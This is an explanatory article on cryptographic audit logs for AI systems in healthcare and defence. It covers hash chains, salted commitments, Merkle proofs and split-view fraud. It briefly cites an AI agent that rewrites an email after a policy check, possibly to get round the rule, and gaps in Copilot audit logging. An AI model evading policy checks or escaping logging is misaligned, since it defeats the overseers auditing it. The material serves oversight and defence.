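# Verifiable Encrypted Logs for Auditing AI in Healthcare and Defence

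## What these logs are for and whom they must satisfy

A verifiable encrypted log is a running record of what an AI system did that someone other than the system's owner can check without reading all of it. Each entry describes one event, such as a call to a model or a doctor's decision to override the model's advice. Some of the techniques behind these logs make later changes detectable, and others keep the contents unreadable to anyone not authorised to read them. Hospitals and armed forces need both protections, but most of the systems that offer both for AI are still prototypes.

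The auditor, the person or body entitled to check the AI system, needs the same material that the system's owner has to protect. To judge whether a hospital's assistant gave safe advice, an auditor has to know the patient history that staff gave it. On an intelligence network, the equivalent evidence is classified reports. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents, programs in which a model acts by calling other software. Whether an action was permissible depends on who asked for it, what the request allowed and how the action uses earlier information, and the evidence for all of this is in private text. The paper therefore proposes that an outside service run the audit on encrypted data, without ever holding a decryption key.

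In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues give two reasons for caution about showing everything to an inspector whom everyone trusts. The first is that whoever receives a copy of information controls what happens to it next. The second, which they call the recursive oversight problem, is that an overseer who reads everything becomes a new and unusually well-informed party who might misuse it.

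Strict access rules cannot replace a record either. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency systems that rely on logs, gives the example of a medical emergency, when a doctor may need a file at once and a rule that blocks access is useless. Much of the control therefore has to come afterwards, from evidence of what people and machines did.

### Two invented examples

The first example is a hospital whose AI assistant drafts visit notes and suggests follow-up appointments. The assistant makes 12,000 model calls a day, or about 4.4 million a year. The hospital rents the model from a supplier, and clinicians accept, edit or discard each draft.

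*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a patient safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results and finds that many of the clinicians involved had used an AI assistant to draft their notes. Investigators need to know which version was running, which prompt templates it used and how often clinicians accepted drafts with almost no edits. Today those facts tend to be scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails. Reading all the notes instead would expose thousands of patients' records to answer a question largely about software.

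In the second example, a model summarises intelligence reports for analysts on a classified network with no internet connection. An inspector wants to know whether the summaries omit warnings about unreliable sources, and whether anyone has used the model for prohibited purposes. The inspector has a security clearance, but it doesn't cover every source behind the reports. Most of the engineers who could judge the model have no clearance.

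*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the move from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' was about 90% complete, and that the department wants several models rather than one. An auditor examining a summary from the previous winter would therefore first have to establish which supplier's model wrote it.

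### The parties and what each could falsify

Five parties have a stake in either log. The table gives the access each would normally have and the misconduct open to each.

| Party | May see | Could falsify or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the hospital or the intelligence agency | Everything the system handles | Leave events out, write false entries, or remove awkward details in the name of privacy |
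| Log keeper: often the operator itself, sometimes a contractor | Encrypted entries and their timing | Delete entries, or show different versions of the log to different readers |
| Auditor: a regulator, inspector or internal safety office | Results of checks, and those entries that the rules allow it to open | Publish false findings, or misuse what it has read |
| Person affected: a patient, or someone named in an intelligence report | A patient may see entries about their own care; the subject of a classified report usually sees nothing | Present a forged entry as evidence |
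| Model's supplier | Its own model, and the prompts as well if it hosts the model | Run a different model from the one it names |

The operator is the hardest party to guard against. Hicks writes that if the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat is a malicious operator's control over what reaches the log. Removing confidential details before logging is legitimate and often necessary, but it also gives the operator a plausible excuse for hiding things.

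Control of records matters even when nobody forges them. Hicks cites Horizon, the accounting system behind the wrongful prosecutions of British sub-postmasters, as a case where the operator's privileged knowledge of the system's errors shaped what others could find out. The operator and the log keeper are usually the same organisation, so the organisation being examined also holds the evidence.

Suppliers can see more than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* provides for security-cleared OpenAI engineers to help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". This adds expertise where it is scarce, but it also means that some of the best-informed people on the network work for the company whose product an auditor would examine.

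### Five properties, and how each fails

A log needs five properties to satisfy all these parties, and having four does not guarantee the fifth. Its entries must be unaltered, it must be complete, its contents must stay secret, the named model must have produced the output, and someone must still be able to read the log when needed.

*Former patient claims Kentucky hospital tampered with her medical records*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a lawsuit alleging that two employees opened a woman's electronic record, edited it and deleted the evidence of a letter that had wrongly declared her free of cancer. Her lawyers and a forensics expert needed three years to piece together this account, which remains an allegation.

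*Suspicious Changes to ED Chart Become Central Focus of Malpractice Lawsuit* describes emergency doctors who added to their notes after the visit. One added a detailed neurological examination that conflicted with the family's recollection. The patients' lawyers requested the record system's audit trail, and its time stamps showed the late changes. The trail was useful because the doctors had left it intact when they changed the chart. An AI log has to offer the same protection against an operator who controls both the records and the log.

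A log is complete if it contains every event it should, and failures of completeness are harder to notice. In July 2025 Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, sometimes read a file without leaving the expected record in the customer's audit log. A user could cause this just by asking for a summary without a link to the source file. Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, adds that this could also happen by accident and that another researcher had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025 but, as heise online's *AI assistant* also reported, did not inform the affected customers.

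Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a related tool for building agents, had a similar problem. For about four weeks in 2025 it failed to log four kinds of administrative action, some of which concerned logging itself. Microsoft fixed this by early October. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that logging had again become unreliable for two of the four, and remained so in March 2026. Nobody had to tamper with an entry in either product's logs, so a check for alteration would have found nothing wrong.

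Some integrity checks even pass an empty log. *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype that filters what an AI assistant sees during screen sharing, links its log entries so that edits and reordering can be detected. According to its documentation, the same check accepts an empty log or one with the latest entries cut off. A shortened chain is still valid, so an auditor can detect the cut only by knowing from another source where the log should end. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying their own linked log confirms that nobody has altered or truncated it, which is too strong a claim for a bare chain.

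Secrecy is often breached by people with valid logins, and disk encryption does not stop them because their logins unlock the files. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that the National Health Service dismissed 11 staff and warned 14 others for unlawfully opening records related to the Nottingham knife attacks. At a Cambridgeshire hospital, about 40 staff opened an injured child's records without proper justification.

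England's National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, thinks the true scale of inappropriate access to health and care records is unknown. Her *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) reports that cases often surface only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something. Where software flags suspicious access, hospitals may lack the staff to follow it up. An AI log that copies prompts word for word would give people who misuse their access a second place to find patient information.

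The model name in a log entry is only a claim by whoever wrote the entry. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that each offered one named model), 11 failed a test that compares the answers with the named model's known "fingerprint". On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Failing the fingerprint test is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model is not the one named. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy from such resellers.

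Reputable suppliers may be tempted by milder kinds of substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list using a cheaper model, using a compressed version of the same model and rerouting requests under heavy load. They found that text classifiers did no better than chance at telling a compressed model's output from the original's. A hospital could therefore log the wrong model for months without knowing it.

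The last property is that the log stays readable, which even experts can fail to ensure. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, on Schneier on Security, describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its encrypted 2025 election because one of three trustees lost his key. Requiring all three keys to reveal the result protected voters against collusion between any two trustees, but it also meant that losing one key made the result unreadable. For logs, this risk grows with time, because an investigation may begin years after the event. Hicks argues for storage independent of the operator, because the log may have to outlive the organisation that produced it.

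### The cryptographic parts

Encryption keeps a log secret but provides none of the other four properties. An operator can encrypt a false entry, a log with half its events missing, or the output of the wrong model. If the operator loses the key, encryption makes the log unreadable. Modern methods reveal tampering by an outsider who lacks the key, but the operator normally has the key and can decrypt an entry, change it and encrypt it again.

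Encryption can be symmetric or public-key. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data, and is fast enough for large volumes. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Systems usually combine the two. The hospital could encrypt each entry with a new symmetric key, then encrypt that key with the auditor's public key. This would let the auditor read the entry while keeping it hidden from the company that stores it.

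Changes to a log can be detected using hashes, which are short fingerprints of fixed length computed from data of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, an entry that is later edited will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. Merkle trees, which arrange hashes in branches, make such checks quick for long logs. But hashing cannot replace encryption. An NHS patient number has ten digits, one of them a check digit, so an ordinary computer can hash every valid number within minutes and find the one that matches a given hash.

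A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. A log keeper who signs a hash of the whole log every hour cannot later credibly deny having signed those versions, though the signatures don't show whether the entries are true.

A commitment lets a party fix a fact now and reveal it later, or never. In a common construction, the party draws a long random number *r*, combines it with the hidden data *m*, and publishes the hash *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). The random number prevents the guessing attack that worked on patient numbers. To open the commitment, the party reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*; no other data will produce the same hash. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, has the supplier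 publish a hash of its reference model at the start. This binds the supplier to that model without revealing anything to competitors about how it works.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting an auditor verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a barman checking a customer's age. A driving licence also reveals a name and address, whereas a cryptographic proof could show only that the customer is old enough. The hospital could likewise prove that every committed entry for Tuesday records a clinician's approval, without opening any of the 12,000 entries. The proof covers only what the committed entries record, so it would still be valid if a clinician clicked "approve" without reading, or if 300 calls never reached the log.

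Another approach uses trusted hardware. A processor isolates a program even from the machine's owner and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a public agency that scores funding applications with AI. Without access to the model, an outsider could check that the agency loaded the approved model and prompt, that it evaluated the submitted file, and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

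The check relies on certificates from the processor's manufacturer, so the manufacturer becomes another party that everyone has to trust. The agency could also discard the signed result after it leaves the processor's protected area and before it enters the log, in which case the log would contain no sign that the evaluation took place.

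## What an entry contains and what it gives away

An auditor cannot judge an event if its log entry holds too little detail, and cryptography cannot recover details that the software never recorded. But each extra detail is also something the log can leak, sometimes even to people who cannot decrypt it.

The table shows an invented entry for one call to the hospital's assistant. MedLog, a proposed format for clinical AI logs, records similar information in nine fields.

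| Part of the entry | Hospital example | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The name the hospital requested and the name the supplier reported | Which supplier a department uses, and when it switched |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, prompt template 14 | Little by itself |
| Input | Visit notes, patient number, the clinician's request | The patient's identity and condition |
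| Retrieved documents | Two earlier laboratory reports | Which tests the patient has had |
| Tool calls | A search for free appointments at the heart clinic, with its results | The likely diagnosis |
| Output | A draft note suggesting follow-up in six weeks | The patient's condition |
| Human action | The clinician changed six weeks to two and signed | The clinician's working habits |
| Time | 14:07 on Tuesday | The patient's identity, to anyone with the appointment list |

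### Reconstructing a model call

A log should record both the model name that the software requested and the name that the provider reported back. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a test system for AI agents that records both because a requested name may not always lead to the same underlying model. Neither name proves which model ran, but a mismatch would give an auditor an early warning.

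Settings affect the answer too. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and a seed is the starting number for that random choice. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common field names for monitoring software, has fields for both. By its definition, repeating the seed makes the same result more likely, but not certain. Suppliers also change model weights and request routing without notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, points out that rerunning an old call is therefore a new experiment, not a reproduction. Since an auditor can't count on regenerating an answer from its settings, the entry has to contain the answer.

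The model's input includes the clinician's question and any standing instructions, earlier messages and retrieved documents that the software adds. The answer may depend on any of these. TRACE stores the complete context before each call and the exact request it sends, so a researcher can read what the model received. Ordinary monitoring may leave this out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the standing instructions and output messages opt-in fields, so a hospital that kept the defaults could record the model's temperature setting but not its advice.

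The log needs to identify the exact version of each document the assistant retrieved, because a hospital may correct a laboratory report after the assistant has read it. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library with six kinds of event: a source document, a retrieval, a transformation of data, a model's inference, a decision and a human sign-off. Each event links to the events it depended on, so a reviewer can trace a suggested appointment back to the reports behind it. The log can store a document's hash instead of its contents, which identifies the version the assistant used. The hospital must then keep the old version after a correction, or no document on file will match the hash.

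A log entry for a tool call needs to record more than the fact that the call took place. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database query but omits its arguments and the data it returned. The paper also describes an agent whose first email triggers a policy check. The agent rewrites the email, and a human approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get round the rule.

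A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues allow for three verdicts: the system complied, the system broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that the verdict is always the third when a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry has. Suppose the hospital forbids the assistant to book appointments without a clinician's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot determine from it whether the assistant complied, even with 4.4 million entries a year.

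Recording this much need not slow the system noticeably. Aegis is a filter that checks each tool call before it runs and stores the call's arguments, its output and the decision to allow or block it. In a test reported by Nian and colleagues, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

The human part of the entry should include the final text the clinician signed, because the label "edited" alone could mean a corrected comma or a reversed diagnosis. Ojewale and colleagues would also log decisions about the system itself, such as the approval of a new model version, along with who was responsible, their reasons and any conditions. An auditor can then use the time of each call to work out which version and which approvals were in force.

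Existing software often fails to record the grounds for an action. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested six trace formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, for seven things an investigator would need. These include the inputs, the policy that applied, the authorisation, the model's reasoning and the state of the system afterwards. The formats scored between 42.9% and 85.7%, equivalent to three and six of the seven. All six recorded the action, but three had no record of the policy, and none exposed the model's reasoning. The scores are a weak guide to what a carefully configured hospital system would record, because the study used one hand-made example per format and one person classified the results.

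ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, may soon set an agreed minimum for what an entry contains. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator may be able to log that text. The text does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the wording of reasoning steps only partly reveals which steps mattered to the result. An auditor can still search the text for useful clues, such as a mention of the wrong patient, but should treat it as another output of the model rather than an explanation.

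### Splitting the entry in two

An entry complete enough for an audit is close to a copy of the patient's file, so designers split it in two. They encrypt the full record and keep it in a store with strict access rules. They give a much smaller evidence item, mostly hashes and a signature, to people who should not read the record, or even to the public.

During an audit, the auditor checks the full record against the evidence item. Suppose an auditor has held the item for a call since March and asks about the call in September. The hospital decrypts the full record and hands it over, and the auditor recomputes the hashes. If anyone has changed the record since March, the hashes won't match those in the item. If the hospital has lost the record, the item shows that an event took place but not what happened.

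Ojewale and colleagues propose a version of this split in which the shared log holds hashes and edited summaries that point to fuller internal logs. A supplier could also give a hospital a signed pointer to an entry in the supplier's own log, along with a few harmless facts such as the model version. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype leaves encryption to whoever deploys it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' actions against digitally signed permissions and replaces sensitive values in a call with commitments. The operator can open these later without having to keep personal data in bulk until then.

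### An evidence item of constant size

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, specifies an evidence item in enough detail to calculate its size and prove theorems about it. Each item has a fixed number of fields, *k*. For field *i*, an encoding function φ*ᵢ* takes one part of the event *E*, such as the model version, and writes it as a string of bytes in a standard way. The software hashes the string:

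*fᵢ* = *H*(φ*ᵢ*(*E*))

It then signs the whole list of hashes. Hashes have a fixed length, so a one-line reply and a 40-page file produce items of the same size. Based on experience with industrial systems, Kao considers eight to 12 fields enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work.

With a 256-bit hash, each field takes 32 bytes. Twelve fields take 384 bytes, and a typical 64-byte signature brings the item to 448 bytes. The hospital's 12,000 calls a day would produce about 5.4 megabytes of evidence, or roughly two gigabytes a year. Kao's estimate is higher per item, at "a few gigabytes" for a million items with minimal metadata, but Kao gives no breakdown.

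Kao's prototype averaged 28.4 microseconds per item on a single processor thread. At that speed, a day's evidence for the hospital would take about a third of a second to compute. The test used synthetic events with random contents, and Kao doesn't state how many fields they had. Real records could well be slower to process, but processing would have to be thousands of times slower before clinicians noticed.

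The main theorem concerns binding, meaning that one evidence item cannot fit two different events. Suppose the hospital wants to show the auditor a cleaned-up version of an event in place of the real one. Both versions would have to produce the same hash in every field. Kao requires the encodings to differ in at least one field whenever two events differ. In that field, two different inputs would have the same hash, which is a collision, and finding collisions in a good hash function is infeasible. In symbols, for any efficient attacker *A* on the evidence there is an efficient attacker *B* on the hash function such that

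Adv(binding, *A*) ≤ *k* · Adv(collision, *B*)

where Adv is the attacker's probability of success. The factor *k* arises because the proof guesses which field contains the collision. It hardly matters in practice: 12 fields cost fewer than four bits of a security level that cryptographers usually put at 128 bits for such a hash.

The theorem depends on the encodings. If a designer leaves out the temperature, or rounds the time to the nearest day, two events that differ only in the lost detail will share an evidence item. A bound entry can also be false. Kao proves that an attacker without the signing key cannot forge an item, but the hospital has the key and can sign a false account as soon as the event occurs. Binding only prevents the hospital from attaching a different account to the same item later.

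### Guessing what a hash hides

Kao's theorems don't cover secrecy. Kao warns that poorly chosen encodings could undermine privacy and leaves the choice to designers, but the weakness is in the construction itself. It uses no random input, so the same event always gives the same hashes, and anyone who has an evidence item can test guesses about the event against it.

Hashed patient numbers are easy to recover. One graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, enough to try all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds. An attacker can compare each guess with every item in the log, so a single pass through the numbers could identify all the patients in a year's entries.

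An outsider who sees the hash of a field with few possible values can find the value by hashing each one. If the field records whether the clinician accepted, edited or discarded a draft, this takes at most three guesses. A longer hash would not help, because the number of possible inputs would stay the same. The signature doesn't help either, since it covers the hashes without hiding them. Long documents are safe from blind guessing, but someone with a leaked intelligence report could hash it and confirm that the agency's model had processed it. Nakrani's plain document hashes have the same weakness if outsiders can see them.

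The repair is to turn each field into a commitment with its own random number, called a salt:

*fᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, φ*ᵢ*(*E*))

With a 32-byte salt *rᵢ*, an attacker would have to guess both the patient number and the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The evidence item is still 448 bytes long. The hospital keeps the 12 salts in the encrypted record, which adds 384 bytes, and reveals each salt only when it opens the corresponding field to the auditor. The commitments are still binding, because opening the same field in two ways would require a collision.

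These salts must stay secret. Systems that store passwords often keep the salt next to the hash, because it only needs to stop attackers from reusing precomputed tables. Here, publishing the salt would make the ten-second attack possible again. Each field also needs its own salt. If the fields shared one, the hospital would reveal it whenever it opened the model version, exposing the patient number to guessing. A field can't be opened if its salt is lost, although destroying a salt deliberately can help delete personal data.

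Empty fields need salts too, because the unsalted hash of an empty value is always the same. Outsiders would recognise it and learn, for example, that the assistant had retrieved no documents. RFC 9901, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2025 standard for revealing selected fields of signed data, covers related problems, including the randomness of salts and the use of decoy hashes to hide how many fields a record has.

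### What outsiders can learn without decrypting

Without salts, the same patient number always gives the same hash, so an attacker who sees 14 matching items in a month can guess that they belong to someone who needs a lot of care. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) warns that hashes can still act as linkable identifiers, and advises against publishing them when a source's identity is sensitive. Fresh salts remove the link, but they also prevent an auditor who has only the evidence items from grouping the entries about one patient.

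As a compromise, the hospital could log a pseudonym that it computes from the patient number with a secret key and changes every month. Outsiders cannot guess the number without the key, but they can still count each patient's entries within the month. Identifiers for staff and software raise the same difficulty. Ojewale and colleagues rely on stable identifiers so that auditors can follow one deployment over time, but they also warn against using logs to surveil workers. The hospital could leave the model's identifier readable and hide the clinician's, but in a small clinic even the deployment's name may reveal that the clinician is one of two doctors.

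Encryption barely changes a record's length, so the length also reveals something about the contents. Kao notes that a larger record may indicate imaging data or a long clinical note. Constant-size evidence items solve this only for the evidence, because the encrypted records behind them still vary in length. Padding the records with meaningless bytes before encryption can make their lengths equal.

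Padding every record to the same length can greatly increase storage. If the hospital's records average 20 kilobytes but a few reach one megabyte, padding them all to one megabyte would increase daily storage from 240 megabytes to 12 gigabytes, a factor of 50. Padding each record to the next power of two would at most double the total. Outsiders could then distinguish only 11 sizes between one kilobyte and one megabyte, but they could still tell a short note from a long one.

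The timing and number of entries reveal activity. Someone who knows a clinic's appointments could match a patient to an entry by its time, and on a military network a burst of entries could reveal the pace of operations. The hospital could hide much of this by publishing one hash each hour covering that hour's entries, about 500 on average. It would also have to send the encrypted records to any outside storage company in hourly batches, or the company would see when each record arrived.

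Kao reports that batching routine events also cuts the cost of anchoring, which means recording a hash in an external log, by a factor of 10 to 100. But batching delays anchoring, and until the hour ends, the hospital can alter or drop an entry without contradicting anything it has published. For high-stakes events, such as giving a patient a controlled drug, Kao suggests that operators may need to anchor each one separately. That strengthens the evidence but weakens secrecy, because outsiders would see that something important had happened, and when.

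If the hospital publishes the individual items as well, the size of each batch still shows how busy the wards are. The hospital could hide this by adding dummy items to bring every hourly batch to 2,000. This would raise the daily volume of evidence from 5.4 to 21.5 megabytes, which is still a small amount of data. However, an auditor can normally check for missing entries by comparing the number of items with the number of calls on the supplier's bill. With dummies included, this check works only if the auditor, unlike the public, can find out how many items are real.

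## How a log shows that nothing was altered

A signed evidence item fixes the contents of one event. But the hospital has the signing key, so it could replace the item with a different one and sign that. To expose this, the log must link its entries, and an outsider must hold something that the hospital cannot change.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it. When entry *Xᵢ* arrives, the software hashes it together with the previous link:

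*Cᵢ* = *H*(*Cᵢ₋₁*, *Xᵢ*)

Suppose someone at the hospital changes entry 500 so that the assistant appears to have suggested follow-up in two weeks instead of six. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for *C*₅₀₀ that doesn't match the stored one. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain on 10,000 invented actions by an AI agent. Entries were edited, deleted and reordered, at ten positions each. The chain exposed every change except one edit and one deletion, both at the last entry, because each entry stores only the hash of the one before it and no entry followed the last.

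These simulated attackers did not recompute the later hashes. An operator who controls the store can change entry 500 and recompute every hash from that point on. For a year of the hospital's evidence items, this would take an ordinary computer a few minutes, and the new chain would pass every check.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) concede that the hash chain in *BioFirewall*, a program that screens AI-planned genome edits, does not detect a rewrite by someone with full control of the log. Kodathala (2026) writes that in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that decides which tool calls an AI agent may make, such a rewrite is detectable only if the latest link is also on record elsewhere. Mixing a secret key into each hash would prevent an undetected rewrite by an intruder who can write to the store but lacks the key. The hospital has the key, so it could still rewrite the log undetected.

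Removing entries from the end of a chain is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ali and colleagues' checker can therefore compare the log with a final hash and an entry count that the auditor has kept separately. BioFirewall leaves it to whoever deploys it to ensure that these two values are kept.

### Destroying old keys

Forward-secure logging protects the entries a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property in 1997, and *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to achieve it with little computation.

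The logging machine starts with a secret key *A*₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere has a copy. After adding entry *j* to the chain, the logging machine uses key *Aⱼ* to compute an authentication code, a keyed hash that nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes the key, together with a fixed label, to get the next one:

*Aⱼ₊₁* = *H*(label, *Aⱼ*)

Finally, it erases *Aⱼ*. In the scheme's conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, each entry's encryption key also comes from *Aⱼ*, so erasing the old keys keeps earlier entries secret as well.

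An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the key *A*₁₀₀₁. Recovering earlier keys by reversing the hash is infeasible, so the intruder cannot produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 1,000 entries. The intruder could cut the log back to entry 900, but would need *A*₉₀₁ to add entries from there or write the closing entry that a finished log must have. The trusted machine can derive every key from *A*₀ and will notice the gap the next time the two machines communicate.

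Entries written after the takeover are unprotected, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. The scheme also assumes that the machine erases its keys. A hospital that planned to rewrite its own log could keep a copy of *A*₀ from the first day and compute every later key from it. Forward security can therefore protect an honest hospital's log from intruders, but an auditor who distrusts the hospital needs a further safeguard.

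Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record the current links of each other's hash chains. If two hospitals did this every hour, neither could rewrite last month's entries without contradicting the other's log.

### Merkle trees

A log head is a signed hash that summarises the whole log at one moment. In a chain, the head is the latest link plus a signature. To check one entry against the head, an auditor needs a hash for every entry between the two. The hospital's log would reach 2.9 million entries after about eight months, and an average check would then require 1.45 million hashes, or 46 megabytes.

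*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a tree instead of a chain. For a log of 80 million events, its proof that an event was in the log took three kilobytes, while a chain might need 800 megabytes. Merkle trees were already a familiar way to summarise fixed data. The paper's new contribution was an efficient proof that two versions of a growing tree contain the same past events.

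The tree below covers eight entries. Each single letter is the hash of the entry under it, and each higher hash has a longer name that shows which entries it covers.

```
                  abcdefgh
                /          \
           abcd              efgh
          /    \            /    \
        ab      cd        ef      gh
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
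      1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same tree. Under the rules that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the software puts a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes:

*f* = *H*(0, entry 6)

*ef* = *H*(1, *e*, *f*)

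Without these markers, someone could pass off the pair *e*, *f* as an entry.

Suppose an auditor holds the head *abcdefgh*, and the hospital hands over entry 6. The inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log, consists of the three hashes *e*, *gh* and *abcd*. The auditor works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 6 to get *f*.
2. Combine *e* and *f* to get *ef*.
3. Combine *ef* and *gh* to get *efgh*.
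4. Combine *abcd* and *efgh* to get the head.

If the result equals the head the auditor already held, entry 6 is in the log exactly as the hospital presented it. Changing one letter of the entry would change *f* and every hash above it. The auditor does not need to read the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that the hospital has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor saved the head when the log had six entries. The tree had no *gh* then, so its head combined *abcd* and *ef*. Now that the log has eight entries, the hospital sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*, and the auditor computes both heads from them:

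old head = *H*(1, *abcd*, *ef*)

new head = *H*(1, *abcd*, *H*(1, *ef*, *gh*))

Both results must match the signed heads. The calculations share *abcd* and *ef*, which cover the first six entries, so those entries must be the same in both versions. If the hospital had altered entry 2 in between, it would have needed to find two different sets of entries with the same hash, which is infeasible.

An inclusion proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree below the head. A tree of 2.9 million entries has 22 such levels, because 2²² is the first power of two above that number. The proof contains at most 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes in total. A consistency proof can contain one more hash. Doubling the log adds only one hash to either proof.

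Building the tree also takes little computing time. The 2009 prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, adding the hospital's 12,000 daily calls would take about seven seconds.

Crosby and Wallach extended the tree to prove that a search result leaves nothing out. Suppose the hospital flags every entry in which a clinician overrode the assistant. Each branch of the tree is also flagged if any entry below it is, and the hashes higher up cover these flags. When the auditor asks for all overrides, the hospital can skip a branch only by showing that its flag is off. The auditor could review a day's 300 overrides without downloading the other 11,700 entries. The method would miss an override that the hospital never flagged.

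### Split views

*Right to History* (2026) applies the log design of Certificate Transparency to the actions of AI agents. The design has a weakness when the log keeper has something to hide, because both proofs start from a head and the keeper chooses which head each reader gets.

A dishonest hospital could keep two versions of its log. In the version for the regulator, the assistant suggests follow-up in six weeks and a clinician changes it to two. In the version for the patient's lawyer, the assistant's original suggestion is two weeks. Each version is a well-formed tree with its own signed head, so the regulator and the lawyer would both receive valid inclusion proofs, and valid consistency proofs every month afterwards.

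With a good hash function, two different histories cannot share one head, so a hospital that shows two readers different histories must give them different heads. This doesn't prevent the fraud, but anyone who holds both heads can detect it. Two different heads for the same number of entries, both signed by the hospital, are proof of misconduct, because nobody without the hospital's key could fabricate them.

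Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their auditing by showing different views to different readers, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Hicks cites a proof by Chase and Meiklejohn that a dishonest server cannot show inconsistent versions of a Certificate Transparency log without being caught. The two positions are compatible because the server is caught if readers exchange what they have seen, and the standard does not cover how to do this.

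The Agent Flight Recorder tests included ten split views. Checking the chain exposed none of them, with or without a Merkle tree. Comparing them with heads that the original log had already published on a blockchain exposed all ten.

A record of an AI conversation can fork into different histories without fraud. *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable transcripts, warns that forks in these records can't always be interpreted as they are in linear logs. For example, a clinician might go back to an earlier question and reword it, which creates two legitimate branches. The hospital can avoid confusion by logging both branches, in order, as separate entries.

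### Whom the reader has to trust

The remedies for split views either give all readers the same head or help them discover that they have different ones. These remedies differ in whom the reader has to trust.

| Remedy | What the reader relies on | How the hospital could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Readers compare heads | At least one honest reader who sees the others' heads | Keep the readers from exchanging heads |
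| Witnesses countersign heads | Enough honest witnesses, independent of the hospital | Persuade some of them to sign two conflicting heads |
| Consortium ledger | More than two-thirds of its members | Collude with a third or more of the members |
| Public blockchain | A network that keeps running and never rewrites its past | Publish from two addresses and give each reader a different one |

Comparing heads takes almost no effort. In Crosby and Wallach's design, readers pass every head they receive to several auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. The log keeper could also publish its heads, for example in a newspaper. Leaving the comparison to readers works poorly for hospitals, because a patient's lawyer and a regulator may never be in contact. *VCT* rejects as impractical the idea that all users of private AI conversations could audit a public log together.

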